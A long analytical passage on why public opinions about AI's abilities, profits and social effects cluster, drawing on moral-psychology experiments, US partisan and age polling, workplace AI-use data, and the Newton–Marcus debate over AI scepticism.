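These people may have been reasoning well, basing their moral views on what they believed to be the facts. Someone who opposes the death penalty because it fails to prevent murder ought to say both that it is wrong and that it doesn't work. To test this explanation, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either moral or immoral in itself. The essays didn't mention its costs or benefits. Readers' moral views moved toward the essay's position, and so did their views of the facts. Those who read that capital punishment was wrong became more inclined to think that it killed innocent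 people and failed to prevent crime.

The experiment shows that a moral argument can change factual beliefs without supplying any facts, but it doesn't fully show why. Liu and Ditto think that people want their beliefs to fit together and find it easier to change their estimates than their moral reactions. But an essay arguing that executions are morally wrong may also have reminded readers of stories about wrongful convictions, which they then took into account. The essay would still have changed their factual beliefs, but partly through what they remembered rather than a wish for consistency.

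This account applies easily to AI. An illustrator who believes AI companies stole her work has a moral objection that doesn't depend on how good AI pictures are or how rich the companies become. If she reasons like the people in the experiment, she will also come to think that the pictures are poor and the companies are heading for bankruptcy. An enthusiast who thinks inventors have a right to build what they like could hold that view even if the consequences were bad, but he will be tempted to believe they won't be.

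It may also explain, better than the affect heuristic does, why people have such firm views on AI's finances. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto build on the psychologist Melvin Lerner's idea that people want to live in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve. Someone who wants this will think a company that behaves badly ought to fail and a brave one ought to succeed, but the stock market and the price of computer chips do not depend on what companies deserve.

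In Liu and Ditto's studies, moral and factual beliefs matched more closely among people who had a strong moral view of an issue or considered themselves well informed about it. People who write about AI for a living tend to do both. Cao (2026), in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements without making them more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a belief people held with strong moral conviction.

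Critics and defenders of AI can both make this error, but only to the extent that their moral views don't depend on results. Someone who favours AI only because she expects it to cure diseases isn't making a mistake when her moral and factual beliefs agree, and neither is someone who opposes it only because he expects mass unemployment. Liu and Ditto also found that moral and factual beliefs matched more closely among conservatives than among liberals. That finding concerns American politics, and since both critics and defenders of AI include conservatives, it doesn't show that either camp is more prone to the error.

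### Mood affiliation

The economist Tyler Cowen described a similar habit in *The fallacy of mood affiliation*, a 2011 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He thinks people first choose a mood, such as optimism or pessimism, and then collect views that match it, although those views ought to be independent of one another.

His examples include errors by optimists. He writes that people who know that air and water have become cleaner dismiss well-founded accounts of particular environmental problems because they feel an urgent need to counter any pessimistic view. Similarly, an AI enthusiast who has been right about the technology's progress might dismiss a well-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a delusion. A pessimist might refuse to believe that a system had helped doctors find tumours, for fear of seeming to side with the companies.

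Cowen offered an observation, not an experiment, and economists have disputed its details. One article on Econlib, an economics website, calls the idea important but says three of his four examples don't fit his own definition. Another accepts that moods lead people astray but argues that some moods are symptoms of error. A mood can also be a reasonable summary of evidence. Someone who has looked at AI's finances, its accuracy and its effects on schools and found all three worrying will be gloomy as a result.

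Mood affiliation is therefore easy to suspect but hard to prove. A more useful sign is how someone reacts to good news that bears on only one of the claims. Someone whose opinions came from a mood will feel that the news must be wrong, while a person who had relied on evidence can accept it calmly.

### Experiments on opinions about AI itself

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied whether people's beliefs about AI's reasoning affect how they judge an example of that reasoning. They gave 129 students at a Chinese university two texts on why Chinese children might lack critical thinking, one written by Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan and the other by a student. The chatbot's text was well organised but included invented evidence. The student's was livelier and easier to follow but poorly argued.

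Nobody told the students which text was written by AI, but about nine in ten guessed correctly. On a five-point scale for logical argument, students who had just had a half-hour lecture on logic gave the AI text an average of 3.46 and the human text 3.78. Students without the lecture gave them 3.56 and 4.20. Their reasons were often one-sided. Among those with the lecture who preferred the human text, 82 percent gave only positive reasons for its score, although the text had obvious faults. Some of those who preferred the AI text praised its evidence, which was fabricated.

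The researchers then repeated the exercise with another group, using 23 questions about AI writing instead of an open question. Of the 204 students whose answers they analysed, half scored the AI text lower and about a third scored it higher. Students' opinions about the logic of AI writing best predicted which text they preferred. Cun and colleagues conclude that people judge AI's reasoning by what they already believe about it, and that believers and doubters are both biased.

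The design can't support so firm a conclusion. The students scored the texts before answering the questions about AI writing, and most had worked out which text was the chatbot's. A student who had just found the AI text illogical might well report that AI writing lacks logic, so the score could have caused the opinion. The study also used only one pair of texts. In one of its tables, the students who preferred the AI text had a lower average opinion of AI's logic, which contradicts the paper's explanation unless the columns are mislabeled.

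If the bias is real, it affects believers and doubters alike, since believers overlooked false evidence and doubters overlooked sound structure. But it concerns only claims about AI's abilities, so it doesn't show that someone who thinks AI reasons badly will therefore expect it to lose money or harm society.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A stronger test would change one belief in randomly chosen people and measure the others, as Finucane and colleagues did with nuclear power. The researchers would first record who was enthusiastic about AI and who opposed it. One group could read an accurate report that an AI system had passed a difficult technical test, with nothing about profits or social effects. Another could read an argument that AI companies had wronged artists by using their work without permission, with nothing about how good the systems are. A third would read nothing.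 Everyone would then answer questions on all three claims.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | After the report on the test | After the argument about artists |
|---|---|---|
| Careful inference | Belief in AI's ability rises, and forecasts of profit rise somewhat. Some feared harms shrink and others grow. | Belief in AI's ability stays the same. Forecasts of profit fall a little if lawsuits seem likely. |
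| One feeling | People whom the news impresses become more favourable on all three claims. Those it frightens see more harm and less benefit. | People become less favourable on all three claims. |
| Group values | Enthusiasts and opponents move apart, and the average may hardly change. | Opponents become more hostile and enthusiasts dismiss the argument. |
| Moral consistency | Little changes beyond careful inference, because nobody's moral view has changed. | People whom the argument persuades also lower their opinion of AI's abilities and prospects. |

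The explanations based on feeling and on moral consistency predict much the same response to the argument about artists. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure changes in how much people like AI and in how wrong they think its makers' conduct is, and then see which change came with lower estimates of AI's ability and profit.

The test would also need many people. If changes were as small as in the nanotechnology experiment, and answers to a four-point question varied as much as usual, each comparison would need roughly 500 people per group, or about 3,000 for three groups in each of two camps. Enthusiasts would be the hardest to find because there are so few.

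## How much do party, work and experience of AI explain?

Feeling, values and moral conviction may explain why a person's answers about AI tend to go together, but not why one truck driver dreads the technology and another looks forward to it. Writers who report on the polls usually explain such differences by party loyalty, fear for jobs or experience of the tools. Most of the evidence on all three comes from the United States.

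### The parties change places

Americans' views on AI have shown some partisan sorting, meaning that opinions line up with party loyalty, since Pew began asking about AI in 2021, but the more worried party has changed. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) tracked the share of each party that felt more concerned than excited about AI, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

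| Year | Democrats more concerned | Republicans more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |

The Republican figure for 2021 is calculated from the gap of about 15 points reported for that year in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2026 Democrats were the more worried party, by seven points in figures Roser compiled.

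Between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, worry about AI rose by 15 points among Democrats and about 13 among Republicans. By 2025 it had risen another five points among Democrats but fallen nine among Republicans, so the drop among Republicans accounts for nearly two-thirds of the change that brought the parties level.

Comparing independents with each party helps to show that Republicans are the ones who differ from the rest of the country on AI, because they are less worried about it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, a poll from September 2026, found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April found unfavourable views of AI among 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats. If loyalty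 to the Democrats were driving the hostility, independents should be about halfway between the parties, but they were closer to the Democrats in the YouGov poll and slightly more hostile than the Democrats in the Fox News poll.

### What the parties disagree about

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 survey in which supporters of both parties gave almost the same answers on several subjects, including whether the government should regulate AI strictly. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found modest gaps the same year. Axios reported another in May 2026 from its annual poll with the research firm Harris.

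| Belief | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make me more productive | 29% | 29% | 0 | Cobb County Courier |
| AI will make people less lonely | 22% | 19% | 3 | Cobb County Courier |
| AI will hurt me personally more than help | 30% | 23% | 7 | EPIC |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 | Cobb County Courier |
| AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 | Axios |
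| AI will hurt the environment more than help | 37% | 28% | 9 | EPIC |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |

The last gap, from the most recent poll in the table, is much bigger than the others, so the parties' views may be moving apart. But YouGov's figure counts only people who called the risks "very serious", and members of one party can use strong words more readily without being much more likely to worry. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an Associated Press poll from October in which people in both parties were still worried.

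None of these questions is about the commercial claim. The productivity question comes closest to a capability claim, since a tool has to work to make someone more productive, and the parties gave identical answers to it. Party loyalty seems to affect what people fear from AI more than what they think it can do.

Party gaps of this size could produce very few packages of matching views. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, that half the public gives a favourable answer on each of the three claims, and that only party connects the answers. If the parties are 24 points apart on every claim, 62 percent of one party and 38 percent of the other give each favourable answer. The share of people whose answers are all favourable or all unfavourable would then be 0.62³ + 0.38³, or 29 percent, compared with 25 percent if party made no difference. A seven-point gap would leave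 the share at about 25 percent, and even a 50-point gap would raise it only to 44 percent.

### Do voters follow their leaders?

Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, his administration has promoted AI with lighter rules and new infrastructure. Voters with no firm view of a technology may adopt the view of a politician they trust, so this gave Republicans a new reason to feel comfortable with AI and Democrats a new reason to distrust it.

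The best evidence for party as an explanation comes from the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 it was 12 points higher, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X had widened too. In the same poll 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies, but that is hard to reconcile with a third of Democrats saying they had become more positive about AI.

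Anthropic was an exception, with a score that differed by only one point between the parties, although it sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people were judging the technology, the two companies should have had similar party gaps, so many people are probably judging which political side a company seems to be on.

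The widening gaps for TikTok, Meta and X support that reading, because most people know those companies for social media. But most Americans are unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, so some may have given his company a middling score because they had no opinion of it.

The timing fits less well for worry about AI itself. Democrats' worry rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so opposition to Trump's policy can't have caused that rise. Republicans' worry fell between 2023 and June 2025, but Trump was in office for only the last five months of that period. He may have influenced Republicans as a candidate, but the dates don't show that he did.

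Leaders can also guide voters only if voters know where the parties stand. Republican politicians are split between the administration and populists such as Josh Hawley, and Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Fox News asked which party would handle AI better, 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, which is within the margin of error. Many of these voters probably had no real preference and named the party they usually vote for.

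Many Republicans disagree with Trump about the speed of AI development. He has opposed slowing it down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. They found concern about the speed in both parties, and two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

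Party matters much more when a question names the government. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted to regulate AI well. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that Democrats were also more skeptical of American regulation in February 2026, although Republicans had been more skeptical in earlier years. Democrats could have lost confidence in the regulators after the 2024 election without changing their minds about AI.

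### Young adults and fear for jobs

Age groups have changed places too. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* compares the centre's June 2026 survey with earlier ones. The table shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, and the share who expected it to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
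|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

In 2024 worry about AI rose steadily with age, but in 2026 adults under 30 were more worried than those aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

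Fear for jobs does not explain which age groups worry most. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses but the most worried about AI. Those aged 50 to 64 are almost as likely as anyone to expect job losses, but they are the least worried.

Job fears do better at explaining whose worry about AI has changed. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among the under-30s, and worry about AI rose by 16. Among people aged 30 to 49, the rises were eight and four points. Among those over 65, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by five points and worry stayed the same, while among those aged 50 to 64 the share rose by three points and worry fell by nine. Four age groups are too few to prove a connection, and each figure could be off by several points. But job fears may well explain much of the recent rise in worry among the young, while older people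 had other, earlier reasons to worry.

Some labour market evidence supports young people's worries about AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) summarises a study of American payroll records that found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell relative to other workers. But it also cites Danish research that found chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years, and an American study that found small gains in jobs and wages up to 2024.

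Axios suggests that young people's anxiety partly explains the Democrats' growing hostility, because younger voters lean left, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect is small. Worry among under-30s rose 13 points between 2023 and 2026. If a quarter of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans are under 30, that rise would add about 3.3 points to the Democratic average and 2 points to the Republican one, a difference of little more than one point. Over the same period, worry among Republicans went from 13 points higher than among Democrats to seven points lower, a swing of 20 points. Age could explain much more of that swing only if young Democrats had moved far more than young Republicans, and in that case party would still matter.

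### Whose jobs?

Few workers expect to lose their own job to AI. Bloom and Makridis used a large Gallup panel that asked workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. About one in eight thought it somewhat or very likely, with no clear difference between Democrats (14.1 percent) and Republicans (13.1 percent). By contrast, 71 percent of Pew's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

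The two questions cover different periods, and Bloom and Makridis left out workers under 25, who have the most to lose if employers stop hiring beginners. But most people who expect AI to destroy jobs seem to be thinking of other people's jobs, or of their own in the more distant future. This is a view about society, which retired people can hold as easily as workers.

Education also fits poorly with the idea that people dislike AI because it threatens their own work. According to Bloom and Makridis, the occupations whose tasks AI can do best are mostly well-paid ones that require a lot of education, so if the idea were right, graduates should be the most hostile. But Fox News listed women without a college degree among the most pessimistic groups, with 60 percent viewing AI unfavourably. In an older survey of several countries, Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of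 the impact of artificial intelligence*, people with more education were often more likely to think AI good for society. Young adults were also often more positive in that survey, and their views have since changed, so the pattern for education may have changed too.

Even when fear for jobs explains hostility to AI, it doesn't explain why people would also think AI is weak. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks on Interstate 35 around the clock. His fear makes sense only if the trucks can drive. Worry about jobs could therefore turn a large part of the public against AI without producing many people who think it weak, unprofitable and harmful.

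### Who uses AI at work?

If using AI made people like it more, the party whose members use it more should also like it more. Bloom and Makridis measured use among 17,369 American workers aged 25 to 65, most of whom were surveyed more than once. They assigned independents to the party each had last named, dropped those who had never named one, and counted workers as frequent users if they used AI at work at least a few times a week.

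| Period | Democrats using AI frequently | Republicans using AI frequently |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| April–June 2025 | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| July–September 2025 | 24.3% | 19.8% |
| October–December 2025 | 27.8% | 22.5% |

Bloom and Makridis then compared workers who were alike in other respects, to see whether party itself made the difference. The next table combines all four periods. A negative number means that Democrats used AI less than similar Republicans.

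| What the comparison holds constant, besides the date | Democrats' lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.8 points |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 points |
| Education | 0.8 points |
| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| All of these | −2.1 points |

Education accounts for most of the 4.8-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use. Among these workers, 57 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans had a degree, and graduates were about 16 points more likely to use AI frequently than people who had never been to college. Multiplying the 27-point difference in degrees by those 16 points gives Democrats a lead of about 4.4 points. Republicans were somewhat more likely to have attended college without getting a degree, which reduces that lead by about 0.4 points and leaves 0.8 points of the gap unexplained by education.

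Among people with similar backgrounds and jobs, Republicans were slightly more likely to be frequent AI users. That comparison may hide some of party's influence, because people's politics can affect which careers they choose. Party, education, occupation and the other factors together accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation in frequent use among workers. Employers probably explain some of the rest. Democrats were about nine percentage points more likely to say their employer had brought in AI tools.

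Groups that use AI more don't always view it more favourably. Democrats used AI more than Republicans throughout 2025, yet by June of that year Democrats were just as worried about it, and a year later they were more worried. Young adults, most of whom use chatbots, have become much more negative about AI. Between men and women, however, more frequent use does go with a more favourable view. Park (2026) found in *The Gender Gap in AI* that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, but that men use them more often and women are more sceptical about what AI will do to their lives.

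Comparing whole groups can also mislead. About a quarter of Democratic workers were frequent users of AI in 2025, and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. These could be entirely different people, in which case none of the frequent users would be more concerned than excited. Bloom and Makridis didn't measure approval, so their data can't show whether the two groups overlap.

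### Do heavy users know a different product?

People may also disagree about AI because they have used very different versions of it. Axios' *The three realities of AI* made this argument in April 2026. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla and was an early researcher at OpenAI, complained that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. He says he spends 16 hours a day instructing groups of AI agents. Someone who asked a free chatbot a trick question in 2024 and someone who watches agents write software all day would make different claims about what AI can do, and both would be honestly reporting what they saw.

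Axios divides people into power users, doubters and resisters. Doubters think of AI as faulty chatbots and funny mistakes, and they don't use its full abilities. If this limited use explains their doubts, their opinion of AI's abilities should rise when they get a better version and learn to use it. Commentators who doubt AI's abilities would be the easiest to test, because they have put their doubts in writing.

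Axios supports the argument with a March 2026 report from Anthropic, which found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may explain this, but so may less successful users giving up. Suppose that 100 people start using a chatbot at work. It succeeds at 80 percent of tasks for half of them and 40 percent for the other half, whose jobs suit it less, so the average is 60 percent. If 40 people from the second group give up, the average for the remaining 60 rises to about 73 percent, although nobody has become better at using it.

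People who give up on the tool may also be right that it isn't useful to them. Karpathy's experience is good evidence of what agents can do with software, where results are easy to check, but much weaker evidence of what they can do for a nurse or a plumber. Both enthusiasts and doubters can generalise too far from their own experience, which for a doubter may be one bad session.

Experts with plenty of experience of AI also disagree about what it can do. Kapoor and colleagues are experienced users, yet they were cautious about AI agents. Disputes like theirs with Jack Clark are mostly about tasks that nobody has yet seen AI do reliably, so more time with today's tools can't settle them.

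Differences in experience with AI explain less about the claim on its social effects than about the other claims. The resisters Axios describes understand AI well, believe they know where it is heading and want nothing to do with it. Axios also mentions a growing number of technically skilled workers who fear that AI will make them obsolete, partly because they know the tools better.

### More use, no more approval

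Chatbot use has grown quickly, but overall opinion of AI has not improved. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of the public more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 51 to 52 percent, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 11 to 9 percent. Opinion worsened noticeably on some subjects, as in the answers to Quinnipiac's question about education. If using a chatbot generally made people approve of AI, the growth in use should have moved the totals in its favour.

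In the Pew survey that Good Faith Media describes, 16 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40 percent a negative one. Even if everyone in the 16 percent had used a chatbot, they would make up only a third of chatbot users. So at least two-thirds of users did not expect a positive effect, though some of them will have been neutral or unsure.

These figures count somebody who tried a chatbot once as a user, but frequent use at work has also more than doubled, according to Bloom and Makridis. Experience may still calm people, since the totals for the whole public could hide new users becoming calmer while people who had never tried a chatbot became more alarmed. But worry rose by 16 points in two years among adults under 30, most of whom are users, so growing alarm among people who avoid chatbots is unlikely to be the full explanation.

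Surveys that compare users with non-users at one moment can't show whether using AI changes people's attitudes, because people who like AI choose to use it. Navigator Research found that people who use AI were more supportive of new data centres in their own communities. This doesn't show that companies could win over the neighbours by persuading them to try a chatbot. The users may have liked AI before they started, or a third factor, such as a job in the technology industry, may have led them both to use AI and to welcome data centres.

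Researchers could test whether using AI changes people's views by giving some people access at random, so that those who already like AI aren't the ones choosing to use it. Bloom and Makridis describe a trial in which professionals with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40 percent faster and did them better. Researchers could run a similar trial for several months with a good paid version, and ask everyone, before and after, about AI's abilities, its makers' prospects and its effects on society. If the argument from unequal experience is right, the people with access should raise their estimate of AI's abilities more than the others do. But the recent record of young adults suggests that many would not become happier about its social effects.

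### A change that reached almost everyone

Differences between groups are smaller than the change in the public as a whole. In June 2026, the parties were seven points apart on Pew's question about concern, and the most and least worried age groups were 12 points apart. The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited had risen by 15 points since 2021. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, traits such as age and politics explained only a small part of the differences in how much people expected to gain from AI.

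Something that reached people of both parties and every age would better explain the overall rise in worry. News coverage is one possibility. Bloom and Makridis found a surge in articles about AI and the economy in some 2,000 American daily newspapers. Much of the alarming material in the news comes from the industry itself. In Axios's view, AI executives' predictions of disrupted jobs are feeding public worry, and by the autumn of 2026 leaders of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

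## How does each camp describe the other?

AI enthusiasts often say that sceptics are in denial, while sceptics often say that enthusiasts are selling something or have believed someone who is. A reader who accepts either description has a reason to dismiss everything the other side says about AI's abilities, profits and harms, which may help explain why views on the three tend to go together.

A fair description of either camp presents a view that real people hold. It also doesn't treat their evidence as refuted until somebody has answered it, because explaining why a person thinks chatbots are useless doesn't show that chatbots are useful. A description that applies equally well to the person who wrote it can't help a reader choose between the two sides.

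### "Fake and sucks"

The technology journalist Casey Newton wrote the best-known description of AI's critics, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, in his newsletter, Platformer, in December 2024, after a Berkeley conference on AI's dangers and governance. He divided the critics into two groups. People who build or study the systems mostly believed that AI is "real and dangerous", while outsiders, who write newsletters and post on social networks, believed that it is "fake and sucks". Newton put himself in the first group.

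He used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry, so the word covers claims about both capability and profit. The "fake" side, as he describes it, argues that language models only predict text, that making them bigger yields smaller and smaller gains, and that investors will therefore probably never recover their money. Someone like Goswami, who thinks that the technology works but the companies are overpriced, fits in neither group.

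Newton had good evidence of AI's abilities. He keeps a file of surprising uses, which in 2024 included detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. On profit, he pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year. He took the spending as a sign that the companies had seen something real, although he admitted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong. Investors can also be right about a technology and still lose money, as many did on Britain's railways.

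Newton based most of his portrait of the sceptics on Gary Marcus, who had published questions that OpenAI's early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, could not answer correctly. GPT-4 later answered them all. Newton accused critics like Marcus of staring at the floor of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling. Marcus told him that companies had trained the newer models on his published examples and that the models still got slight variations wrong. New variations would have tested that last claim, but neither man wrote any in the exchange.

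Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but complained that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do. That is a weak criticism, since a true argument can be useful to people who draw silly conclusions from it.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied the next day that this was a false choice. He expected AI as able as humans to arrive eventually, but by other methods. He thought language models would survive as one tool among many even if the companies' valuations fell. He considered the models wildly overrated and already dangerous, because an AI that can't tell what is true can still write propaganda. Although he disagreed with Newton's forecast, he wanted much the same policy. He agreed that governments should prepare for much more powerful AI, because even a 5 percent chance that he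 was wrong about progress slowing would justify doing so.

Benjamin Riley, a sceptic who writes about AI in education, answered Newton in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* He sorted sceptics into groups and asked whether each believes that AI is fake or that it sucks.

| Group | Examples | Main doubt or objection | Riley's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Language models match patterns well but reason poorly | No |
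| Neuroscientists and linguists | Tom McCoy, Ev Fedorenko | Fluent language isn't the same as understanding | No |
| Critics of AI art and writing | Ted Chiang | Imitation may damage something essential in human culture | No |
| Critics of AI in education | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Students may use it to avoid thinking | No |
| Social critics | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Powerful companies use it at the expense of everyone else | No |
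| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model is bad and workers suffer | Kind of |
| "The Princeton school" | Narayanan and Kapoor | It can do harm but won't kill everyone | No |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison | The limits are worth understanding | No |

Riley also pressed Newton to name "fake and sucks" sceptics other than Marcus. Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI, a site by Amy Castor and David Gerard. So the label describes a few prominent people, but Newton used it for a much larger and more varied group.

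Riley's answers are a little generous to his own side. He firmly denies that Bender thinks AI is fake, yet she later wrote a book called *The AI Con*. Several of his groups also doubt that language models can do much of what their makers promise, which at least resembles the view Newton described. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf wrote that AI is real and the hype is manufactured, a position many of these groups could probably accept.

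Some of Newton's critics then treated him the way they accused him of treating Marcus. Ongweso's *The phony comforts of useful idiots* (2024) turned Newton's title into an insult. Marcus's *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* called him a fan boy and quoted Zitron's accusation that he parrots Mark Zuckerberg to keep his access. But Newton had called for a dedicated AI regulator and warned that the companies might succeed, so the fan boy label fits him poorly. His access to executives has no bearing on whether GPT-4 could answer the questions.

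### Denial and moral panic

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who began working with neural networks in 1989, wrote in VentureBeat three years after ChatGPT's release that the public had fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". He called denial the first stage of grief, and thought people were telling themselves that AI was a bubble because they couldn't bear the thought of machines outperforming them.

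If he were right, the people who fear AI most would rate its abilities lowest, but surveys don't show this. In Rafe and colleagues' study, the most alarmed Americans rated AI slightly higher as a driver than the moderately worried did, and people who expect mass unemployment generally expect the machines to work. Some individuals may well be in denial, but that is a poor description of the worried public as a whole.

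Rosenberg's evidence is also uneven. He was right that AI had become far more capable than most computer scientists expected five years earlier. He argued against the idea of a bubble by citing a Deloitte survey in which 85 percent of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025, and a McKinsey finding that 20 percent already got tangible value from generative AI. But investment also rises during a bubble, and a critic would ask about the other 80 percent in the McKinsey finding.

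He suspected that the new experts on bubbles had been silent about earlier crazes such as the metaverse, the virtual world that Zuckerberg promoted. Zitron, at least, has attacked journalists for repeating Zuckerberg's promises about it. People with money in AI companies could just as easily be accused of believing what they want to believe. So could even Rosenberg, who has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade and would have to admit he had long been wrong if it turned out to be far away.

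The blogger Andy Masley says he keeps meeting people who think that chatbots are "phenomenally stupid, useless, and incapable", that by definition they can't provide anything of value, and that using them is somehow demonic. He finds these beliefs contradictory, because something so incapable could hardly be so evil. He also says that if chatbots can't have any quality, complaining that their quality is low is like complaining that a rock can barely sing.

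Masley says he doesn't mean people who fear AI because it is capable or people who think it is overblown, and he sympathises with both groups. But he names nobody who holds all three beliefs, so it is hard to tell how common that combination is. A self-described centrist who commented on the essay defended milder versions of all three, arguing that chatbots are worse than their loudest promoters claim, add little to many people's lives, and are "in a sense demonic" because they promise vast knowledge and then lie. Those views fit together quite well. Even the stronger claims that AI is useless and evil don't contradict each other, since something can be both, as a fake cancer cure is.

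Masley is more persuasive when he says that some people would still be revolted by chatbots if someone solved every problem on their list. In Liu and Ditto's experiments, people who thought an act was wrong in itself tended to lower their estimate of its benefits, which may help explain this. A moral objection to chatbots may be respectable, but it isn't evidence that they are useless.

His own explanation is about status. He suggests that many people read partly to resemble the sort of person who reads certain authors. A chatbot is useless for that purpose because its answers have no admired author attached, and they also include ideas that a respectable author would have left out. He has little confidence in this theory, and he notices that he has just compared his critics to a friend who joined a cult, which is the kind of move he is complaining about. The theory could also explain enthusiasts,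 since plenty of people like to be seen as the first to use a new tool.

### Two sides of the same coin

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con*. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, they describe most public talk about AI as a sales effort. They say "artificial intelligence" has never meant one coherent set of technologies. Bender says people have used the term since 1955 to raise money for the idea of a machine that does everything, first from research funders, then the military and now investors.

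Critics of AI especially object to what Bender calls "citations to the future", which means answering a complaint about today's product by describing a later one. She says nobody would excuse a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because the next model will do 50. This is one of the most useful criticisms from either side, because readers can check whether a statement answers a complaint this way without guessing at anyone's motives. Some critics make a similar mistake when they answer evidence that a system works by predicting that its maker will go bankrupt. The criticism doesn't apply when the future is the subject, such as when a government is deciding whether to prepare for job losses.

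Bender also says that people who fear AI and people who promote it are "two sides of the same coin", because both tell the public that AI is imminent and inevitable, and calling a system powerful enough to kill everyone is another way of calling it powerful. The two groups do agree that AI is or will be powerful, but they disagree about whether companies should build it. Similarly, two doctors might agree that a drug is potent but disagree about whether anyone should take it, because one thinks it cures patients and the other thinks it kills them. Soares and Yudkowsky want companies to stop building these systems, so it is hard to see their warnings as promotion.

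Hanna adds that the two groups are often the same people. In the interview's computer-generated transcript, she says that *AI 2027*'s lead author works at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left the company in 2024, before the scenario appeared, so either Hanna or the transcript is wrong. This matters because a former employee has less to gain from making OpenAI's products sound impressive.

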